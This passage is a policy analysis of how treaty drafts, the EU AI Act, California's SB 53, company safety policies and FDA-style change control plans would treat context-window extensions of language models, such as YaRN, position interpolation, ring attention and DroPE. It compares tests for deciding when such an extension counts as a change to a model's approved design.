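It is less clear what counts as a parameter. The draft defines parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network" and gives weights and biases as examples. RoPE's base and YaRN's scale factors could also fit this description. LongRoPE's search for scale factors might count as a training run, since the draft's definition of a training run includes processes that optimise parameters by search. This would matter only if the search took more than 10²² operations.

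A fine-tuned extension above that threshold could use only listed techniques. An entry for YaRN wouldn't necessarily specify a maximum window, so the same entry might cover both a fourfold extension and a 32-fold one. The inspectors could still refuse to approve a particular run. The technical body can also approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training, and it would have to decide whether a longer sequence or a higher RoPE base counts as small.

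For a new rescaling method, the restrictions on research matter more than the caps. Article VIII of the November draft restricts improvements to training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the computation needed. A division of the technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled research under monitoring, but nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research.

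Most of the rescaling methods described so far would probably not meet that standard. The pair-by-pair method from Wu, Gu and colleagues, for example, improved only slightly on position interpolation. PoSE needed only an eighth of the usual tokens to extend a model, but if extension makes up 5% of training, as it did for Llama 3.1, this would save only about 4% of the total. A method that let an agent learn reliably from months of its own notes would be a stronger candidate for restriction.

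It is harder to tell whether the draft's ban covers methods that need no training, such as Jet-Long. The article refers to training methods, but the accompanying notes describe a ban that also covers advances in inference (running a trained model). Limits on training wouldn't reveal such research, so to detect it the draft would rely on interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, auditors inside selected organisations and protected whistleblowers.

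The draft could restrict ring attention more than YaRN. Its list of methods used to create frontier models includes "parallelism strategies", meaning ways of dividing work among chips, so ring attention would presumably have to be on the list before a monitored run could use it, even though it leaves the model's predictions the same apart from rounding. YaRN's settings need no approval, although they change the predictions even on a ten-token prompt.

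Article VIII may or may not cover research on faster attention software. UPipe fits longer texts into the same memory, but it doesn't reduce the number of attention scores, so it saves little by the measure the draft uses for its caps. However, the article refers to "computational resources", which could include memory and time. The article also restricts distributed training that would make it possible to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. This restriction might apply to a version of ring attention that worked over slow links between distant sites.

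Article VIII of the earlier treaty text was much broader. It restricted any improvement to frontier methods that raised capabilities or made the "development, deployment, or use" of AI more efficient, which would clearly have included a faster attention program for training.

### How chip monitoring would affect long inputs

The draft would let companies keep running existing models, but inspectors would have to confirm that the chips weren't doing prohibited training. One option is to limit the speed of the links between chips, since training currently needs much faster links than inference does. Ring attention also needs fast links, even when it is used only to run a finished model on a long prompt.

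The draft uses 25 gigabits per second as one of its criteria for treating separate machines as a single cluster, though it doesn't specify a speed limit. If every link in a ring had that speed, each H100 would need a block of about 317,000 tokens for its computation to take as long as the transfer. A million-token prompt divided among eight chips gives each one only 125,000 tokens, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting. A rule intended to prevent training could therefore make long windows less practical.

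Inspectors might also rerun a declared job to check that the operator described it truthfully. They would have to allow for rounding differences, and too wide a tolerance could hide a small change to the model.

*The Closing Window* (2026) analyses a regime based on the MIRI draft and also permits inference on existing systems, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If dangerous models existed, inspectors would have to detect prohibited uses or verify that chips ran only approved models. To verify this, they would have to check position settings as well as weights, because a model with rescaled positions could otherwise pass as the approved one.

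### The reasons for the draft and the objections to it

Scher and colleagues would prefer to base the limits on what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They chose operations instead because inspectors can measure them. They describe the figures as guesses that need further study.

They propose restricting research mainly because better algorithms would undermine any fixed cap. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would fall below the 10²² monitoring line in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the Transformer alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of average progress.

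This argument concerns the cost of training, but a longer window can let a model do more without making training cheaper. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by wanting the technical body to watch for new ways of getting more out of old models, such as better prompting, and to adjust the limits in response. They also concede that their plan depends on progress continuing to require large training runs, and they see early signs that this is changing in models that use more computation while answering. Models that learn from long inputs are another reason to doubt that assumption.

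The research restrictions could prevent useful safety work. OlmPool, for example, showed which designs perform badly after an extension, information an examiner would want. Each of its standard models took roughly 8 × 10²¹ operations to train, so the training would need no approval. But developers could use the same results to choose designs for long contexts, so the study could count as restricted research. The draft allows exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, but these don't automatically apply to the research rules.

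The wording also leaves researchers uncertain, because the draft gives no figures for a "significant" increase in capabilities or a "dramatic" saving in computation. They would have to ask the technical body whether a project was allowed. But this flexibility lets the body respond to methods nobody has thought of yet. A fixed list of banned topics would soon be out of date, and one that named RoPE, for instance, would miss DroPE, which removes RoPE.

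Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary here. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They respond that superintelligence could give a handful of people far more power, with very little public oversight. The strength of this argument depends largely on how likely and how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is. A ban designed for that threat would be hard to justify by the risks of longer context windows alone.

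### The European Union's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk", which brings further duties such as testing and reporting serious incidents. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

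According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold is a proxy for whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the law firm Freshfields explains is the underlying question.

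The YaRN extension took about 0.2% of the computation that went into Llama 2 7B. To reach one third, the developers would have had to train on about 315 billion tokens at the same sequence length, nearly 190 times as many as they used. Even 400 billion tokens in sequences of 32,768, the third row in the table of extensions above, would come to about 30%. Changing the position settings without training uses no training computation, so it never creates a new model by this test.

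Llama 2 7B, at about 8.7 × 10²² operations, falls just short of the 10²³ criterion, and the YaRN extension hardly changes the total. The 400-billion-token extension would raise the total to about 1.1 × 10²³. If the Commission adds the computation for an extension to that for the original training, as the Act does for the systemic-risk threshold, an extension could bring a model under the rules for the first time. The Commission also allows exceptions for models above and below the criterion, depending on how general their abilities are.

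If a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took, Freshfields reports that the test uses a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these figures as if they were the general thresholds, which would make the test much easier to meet for the largest models. The YaRN run used less than 1/200 of the lower figure.

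The Commission requires a modifier who does exceed the threshold to document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the modifier has to meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

Different rules apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that all further development by the original provider, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. Meta could therefore use any amount of computation to extend a Llama model without making it legally a new one. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a 2024 model that its own developer extends in 2026 apparently keeps the 2027 deadline.

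The developer still has to keep the model's documentation up to date, including the description of its architecture and training. An annex to the AI Act gives context window length as an example of the information that providers must give to companies building on the model. A developer that lengthens the window therefore has to update a required document, but doesn't need to have the model approved again.

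The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show compliance, comes closer to a test based on an extension's effects. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must update a model's safety report if they have reason to believe that the report's case for acceptable risk no longer holds. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, whether from further training, new tools or more computation during use. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

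Under the Code, an extension that weakened refusals on long inputs would clearly call for an update to the company's report, however little computation the extension took. But a company that tests the extended model only on short prompts may miss the problem and see no reason to revise the report. Llama 2 7B is far too small for the Code to apply.

### California and the companies' own policies

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Llama 2 7B was trained with less than a thousandth of that. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

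The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a report. Two companies could therefore disagree about whether a fivefold longer context window is substantial, and both could comply. Outsiders can at least compare a company's decision with its published standard.

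Companies also have their own rules for when to repeat a safety assessment, and they revise them often. In the versions published in 2025, the main triggers were:

| Company | What called for a new assessment of an existing model |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A gain in risk-related abilities equal to a fourfold increase in effective training computation, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and other methods |
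| OpenAI | A significant change in how it offers the model, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in ability, if the earlier reports no longer apply |
| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |

All three triggers leave the judgement to the company, and none is defined by a number of tokens. OpenAI's is the easiest to apply to a longer window because it includes significant new features. Anthropic's is more precise, but a longer window could change how often a model refuses harmful requests without raising its abilities fourfold as the policy measures them.

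In August 2025, less than three months after releasing Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic raised the model's context window from 200,000 tokens to one million. The model's name stayed the same, and customers could turn on a test version of the longer window by adding a setting to their requests. In its announcement, Anthropic described uses and prices but not how it had extended the window, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had changed the weights, the position settings or only the limit on what its servers would accept.

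The timing alone wouldn't have triggered a new assessment under Anthropic's policy, since six months hadn't passed. Whether the change met the fourfold test would depend on results at the new length. Anthropic published the results of its safety tests in the model's system card in May 2025, when customers could send at most 200,000 tokens. A customer who relied on the card for an 800,000-token prompt would have been assuming that those results still held at four times that limit.

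## Which definition of a design change gives defensible answers?

A defensible rule has to separate whether a model still matches the approved design from which input lengths the approval covers. To judge whether the design matches, the examiner can ask whether the old and new programs would give the same outputs if they ran the same weights. To define the coverage, the approval can state the longest input the examiner tested. Simpler definitions, based on code, settings, behaviour or computation alone, each give the wrong answer for at least one common method of extending a context window.

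### How researchers use the word "architecture"

Researchers use the word "architecture" inconsistently, sometimes within a single paper. Chen and colleagues claim that position interpolation (PI) does not modify the architecture "in any way". But they also say their experiments left LLaMA's architecture alone except for rescaling the positions, which implies that the positions are part of it. They made the stronger claim for a practical reason, since developers can reuse most of the software they built for the original model.

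Peng and colleagues likewise report no changes to the architecture "other than the calculation of the embedding frequencies". They distinguish YaRN from two rival methods by saying that the rivals modify attention, but also write that YaRN can "alter the attention mechanism without modifying its code". The practical difference was that YaRN worked with the existing FlashAttention 2 software and the rivals didn't yet.

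*Cracks in the Foundation*, the OlmPool paper, lists pretraining sequence length among four "architectural design decisions", along with sliding windows and the rescaling of queries and keys. It also attributes the differences between the OlmPool models to "small changes in the model recipe". The paper focuses on choices developers must make before pretraining, when they cannot yet see how well the model will extend. Pretraining length is one of these choices, even though it does not appear in the finished model's code.

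Gelberg and colleagues use both "recipe" and "architecture" when describing DroPE, which removes the position encoding late in training. They compare it with two other "training recipes" in a figure, and in their discussion they write of "recalibrating the model for the new architecture".

These usages work well enough in research papers, where the method section describes exactly what changed. An approval that covered "the architecture" without further detail would let the developer choose whichever usage was convenient.

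### Five possible tests

A model could count as having the approved design if:

1. it performs the same operations, on parts of the same shapes;
2. its declared constants, such as the RoPE base, are the same;
3. it gives the same outputs on every input the old model accepted;
4. it scores about the same on chosen tests of ability and safety;
5. the change took little computation compared with the original training.

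No published standard sets out these five tests together. The table entries are inferences from the experiments described earlier, and they compare behaviour only on inputs the old model accepted.

| Change | Operations | Declared constants | Outputs on old inputs | Measured behaviour | Added training, as a share of the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed PI, no training | Same | Changed | Changed | Worse, badly so for large s | None |
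| Dynamic scaling | Same, plus a rule that sets s | Same up to the native window | Same | Same | None |
| Ring attention | Same | Same | Same apart from rounding | Same | None |
| Long-context fine-tuning | Same | Same, unless the base rises too | Changed | Often small losses, some gains | About 0.1% to 11% |
| Added sparse attention | Changed | New ones added | Changed | About the same, according to DeepSeek | About 7% |
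| DroPE | Changed | Base removed | Changed | About the same after retraining | About 1% to 20% |

DroPE's additional training ranged from about 1% of the original training for Llama 2 7B to 20% for the longest run on SmolLM-360M, which added 120 billion tokens to the original 600 billion. Gelberg and colleagues give 0.5% for Llama 2 7B, but they assume four trillion tokens of original training, twice the number Meta used. Much of the recovery came early, with SmolLM regaining over 95% of its performance on short-context tests after fewer than 5 billion tokens, or 0.8% of its original training.

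Only ring attention passes all five tests without much argument. For the other changes, the answer depends on the test.

### What each test gets wrong

The result of the operations test depends on how a programmer writes the software. A programmer can implement DroPE by deleting the rotation step, which changes the operations, or by keeping the step and filling its table with cosines of 1 and sines of 0, which rotates every query and key by zero. Both programs compute the same thing, but only the first fails the test. YaRN has the same ambiguity, since a programmer can put its temperature in the softmax or in the rotary table.

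Checking the constants as well closes that loophole, but it also flags rewrites that don't change the rotation angles. If a developer halves every position and doubles every rotation speed, each angle stays the same, because (m/2)·(2θ_j) = m·θ_j, but both entries in the design document are now wrong.

A better version of these two tests would compare what the programs compute. The examiner loads the same weights into the old and new programs, runs both on the same inputs and compares the outputs, allowing for rounding. This comparison is a suggestion, not an established procedure, but it gives sensible results for most of the six changes:

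- Fixed PI and DroPE fail, however the developer has coded them.
- Ring attention passes.
- Dynamic scaling passes at every length the old model accepted.
- Sparse attention passes on prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, because DeepSeek's selector then keeps every token, and fails on longer ones. The examiner therefore has to use inputs up to the full length of the old window.
- Long-context fine-tuning passes if the position settings stay the same, because the comparison ignores which weights the developer ends up with.

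The last result is intentional, because an approved design has to allow new weights. But it also means that the examiner cannot use a comparison of programs to predict how a model with new weights will handle a long text.

Test 3 compares the outputs of finished models. It does check the weights, but it is too strict for a design. Two models built to the same design from different random starting weights give different outputs, so the second would always need a new approval. The test also flags changes that do no measurable harm. Extending Chen and colleagues' LLaMA 13B to 32,768 tokens changed its outputs on short texts, but its predictions were no worse on average. At the original length of 2,048 tokens, its perplexity on books was 6.59 before the extension and 6.54 after.

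Test 3 would pass a dynamically scaled model whose window had grown 16-fold, because the model behaves as it did before on every input the examiner tried and changes only on inputs the test leaves out.

Measured behaviour comes closest to what an examiner cares about, but it also changes with the training data, its order and chance. In OlmPool, models that differed only in their random starting weights scored up to 4.5 points apart on inputs of 32,000 tokens, while rescaling queries and keys lowered scores by 4 to 6 points. A tolerance of four points would sometimes treat a new random start as a new design, and a tolerance of five would sometimes pass a real change in the operations. A developer who kept the design but switched to better training data could also fail. Such a test is useful for deciding whether a particular model is acceptable, but not for deciding whether its design has changed.

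Another problem is that the result of a behaviour test depends on the input lengths chosen. Models can pass on short inputs and still differ widely on long ones. The original LLaMA produces nonsense on inputs far beyond its native window, so every extension that works would fail a test that requires the same behaviour at those lengths.

The computation test is the easiest to apply and the least informative here. All the examples in the table stay below the European Union's one-third threshold, and three of the six changes need no training, so the test would count none of them as a design change. Yet it would count training a second model from scratch to an approved design as a change, because that takes as much computation as training the first, even though design approval is meant to allow this. The EU's rule was written to determine who is responsible for a modified model, not whether two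 models share a design.

### Is an extension part of the recipe?

The way developers now build models supports treating a change in sequence length as a change of "recipe" rather than design. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained at four sequence lengths in turn, with the same operations and weight shapes throughout. If every new length made a new design, that one training run would have produced four designs, and an examiner would have had to study three that nobody planned to release.

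There is also some evidence that a small extension teaches the model little. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of fine-tuning texts made little difference to the result. They suggest that the model is only adapting to the longer window, "as opposed to acquiring new knowledge". Results for Llama 2 7B are consistent with this. With well-chosen examples in its short window, it could already classify texts about as well as an extended version could with a long window.

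This argument is strongest for the extensions of 2023, which used a thousand training steps on ordinary text. It is weaker for recipes that add agent trajectories and hundreds of billions of tokens at the same stage. Classifying a change as part of the recipe also helps only if the approval doesn't depend on the recipe. OlmPool showed that pretraining sequence length can affect how well a model extends, so an examiner might reasonably want that length in the document, whether it counts as design or recipe.

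The case for "design change" is that the weights were trained with position angles on one scale, and PI changes that scale. Peng and colleagues point out that RoPE encodes more than relative distance in practice. The slow pairs never complete a circle during training, so each token has a unique angle relative to the first token, which Peng and colleagues presume the network can use to work out absolute position. After PI with s = 16, the angle that used to mark token 100 marks token 1,600. The weights remain fitted to the old scale until further training corrects them.

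On this view, the position settings are part of the design, so changing them changes the design. Peng and colleagues' wording supports this, since they list the rotary frequencies as an exception to their statement that the architecture stayed the same. The examiner's evidence also supports it, because a fixed rescaling changes the outputs even on a ten-token prompt, and tests on short inputs are a poor guide to safety on long ones.

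However, this case applies to fixed rescaling but not to dynamic scaling, which doesn't change how the model handles short inputs, or to fine-tuning with the original position settings. The concern about safety on long inputs applies to all three methods, and also to a model that had a million-token window from the start but was tested only on short prompts. That concern is about missing tests, and calling the extension a design change wouldn't provide them.

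### Approving a model up to a tested length

A third view is that the conditions of the approval matter more than whether an extension is classed as part of the design or the recipe. An examiner who has tested a model on up to 32,768 tokens, counting input and output together, could approve it for that length. Anyone who wanted to offer a longer window would have to submit tests at the new length, whether the extra length came from fine-tuning, a changed setting or cheaper hardware, and nobody would have to classify the extension first.

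The length alone isn't enough, because fixed rescaling also changes short inputs. The approval would have to name the position settings, the training stage and any safety filter that the tests relied on. Combined with the comparison of programs, this gives the following answers for the six changes:

| Change | What the examiner would need |
| --- | --- |
| Ring attention | Nothing new below the approved length |
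| Dynamic scaling | Tests above the approved length only |
| Fixed PI | The short tests again, plus tests at the new length |
| Long-context fine-tuning | The short tests again, plus tests at the new length |
| Added sparse attention | A new examination of the design |
| DroPE | A new examination of the design |

Fixed PI fails the comparison of programs, so a strict examiner would put it in the same group as DroPE. The lighter treatment in the table reflects a judgement that repeating the tests should reveal most of what matters, because PI's effect on the angles is known in advance and can be described by one number, s. The same reasoning would cover YaRN and a raised base.

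A company that hosts a model can easily enforce a limit on context length, because it already counts tokens for billing. A limit on open weights is much weaker, since users can change the settings on their own machines. The limit also has to be based on tests at several lengths. Grok 4 Fast's success on harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so a test at 50,000 would be little help in predicting how the model behaves at 100,000.

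The main objection is that length is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. In the Kalamang tests, a few well-chosen examples helped about as much as the whole grammar book. GPT-4o became less safe with only a few hundred words of related text. An agent can also work through far more text than fits in its window by keeping notes. A tested length is therefore only the limit of the evidence, not the length at which a model becomes dangerous.

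### Gains that don't come from the model

Some researchers would go further and say that approving a model is never enough by itself. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that rules focused on models become less effective as more progress comes from "non-model gains", which they define as improvements in ability that don't come from pretraining or standard post-training. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

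They distinguish three kinds, each with examples:

- Inference gain comes from using more computation to answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, teams of agents or fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.
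- Asset gain comes from material that the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data or special hardware.

Goemans and colleagues don't discuss context-window extension, so applying their categories to it is an inference. A longer window can contribute to all three categories because it makes room for longer reasoning, more of an agent's tool output, and a long restricted document in the prompt. The extension itself is harder to classify, because the same improvement is an ordinary part of the model if the developer lengthens the window during mid-training, but looks like systems gain if a user lengthens it later by changing a setting.

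The second case shows why approving a finished model may not be enough. Jet-Long, a method published by NVIDIA's researchers, more than doubled a Qwen3 model's RULER score at about a million tokens without changing its weights. Earlier tests therefore no longer showed how well the model could handle texts of that length.

Goemans and colleagues propose that developers test what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. For an open-weight model, that would mean testing with the best free rescaling methods switched on, at the longest input a plausible user could afford, even if the developer advertises a shorter window. They also want developers to watch public sources for new techniques and reassess released models when one appears. A new rescaling method would be a natural reason to reassess.

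One of the two objections they answer is that the base model still limits what anyone can build on it, and so remains the best place to intervene. They accept that models still matter and want to add other safeguards, not replace the existing ones. They also argue that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous abilities, even if the most advanced abilities stay with the newest models. The evidence on context windows partly supports the objection, because a model's original design limits how far others can extend its context window. Llama 3 8B did badly at sixteen times its native length even with Jet-Long, and OlmPool's weakest design stayed weak after a longer extension.

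The other objection is that the alternatives are premature or unworkable. Rules for companies that build on models would have to cover a huge number of firms, and monitoring customers in the cloud raises legal, technical and commercial problems. Goemans and colleagues concede much of this but think it is better to prepare now than to wait until rules for models have visibly failed. A limit on input length avoids some of these difficulties, because a host can enforce it without reading anyone's text.

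This position paper doesn't measure how large non-model gains are compared with gains from training. Google DeepMind develops models, so it has an interest in where the duties fall. However, it argues for retesting after release, which would add to a developer's work.

### Approving changes in advance

Retesting after every change would be slow if developers had to wait for a new approval each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem with AI medical devices, which manufacturers often want to retrain on new data. A 2022 law lets the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again, as long as it makes and tests them as the plan says.

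Under FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a change control plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be developed and checked, and assess their effects. The 2024 version, which it replaced, explains these parts in detail. A plan should contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The guidance isn't binding, but a device that departs from its approved plan is generally illegal to sell.

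No regulator uses such plans for context windows. The last column of this table shows what one might contain, with invented figures.

| Part of the plan | What FDA asks for | Possible plan for a longer window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the reason for it | Extend from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens with YaRN, s = 16, using up to 10 billion training tokens |
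| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, tests with pass marks, and how users will learn of the update | Ability and refusal tests at 8K, 32K, 64K and 128K, with refusals at most 3 points below the original's short-prompt rate |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | Better work on long documents, against weaker refusals and filters on long inputs |

An examiner could approve the original model and reject the plan, as the FDA can with a device. A developer that later wanted a 262,144-token context window, or wanted to switch to DroPE, would have to apply again.

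FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, including software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. The software's plan allows additional smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification, so the manufacturer can add two new phones without a new application. A heat-sensing camera isn't in the plan and needs a new application. Both changes give the software new inputs, so the need for an application depends on whether the plan specified them. A plan for a language model could similarly specify a context length.

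Another example is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. In one scenario, the retrained model keeps the same false-alarm rate and sensitivity but can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. FDA would require a new application because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A model can therefore match its old scores on every planned test and still need a new examination because it has gained an ability.

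A planned change can also require a new application if the manufacturer changes the test. In a third example, the plan covers retraining software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one it named. FDA would require a new application even though the plan covered the retraining. For a context window, the same rule would prevent a developer from replacing a hard long-text test with an easier one after seeing the results.

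The law also guards against gradual drift. A manufacturer that justifies a new device by comparing it with an older one must normally use the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. Without a similar rule, a developer could extend a window from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens in five doublings. If each doubling could lower refusals by two points from the previous step, refusals could fall by ten points in total without any single step failing.

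Even in medicine, the arrangement burdens manufacturers with obligations on labelling and quality systems (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). FDA recommends that the labelling describe the changes a manufacturer has made and the device's current performance. This practice is worth copying for language models, where the equivalent label would give the longest tested input next to the context window.

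The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A medical device has a stated intended use, and changes under a plan have to stay within it. FDA believes it could rarely judge a change to a device's stated uses in advance. A language model has no comparable boundary, and its users may discover an ability that the developer never tested or advertised. FDA could treat the manufacturer's wish to advertise the new prediction feature as a sign that the device had changed, but an examiner of language models would have to search for new abilities at the longer context length, using a method specified in the plan.
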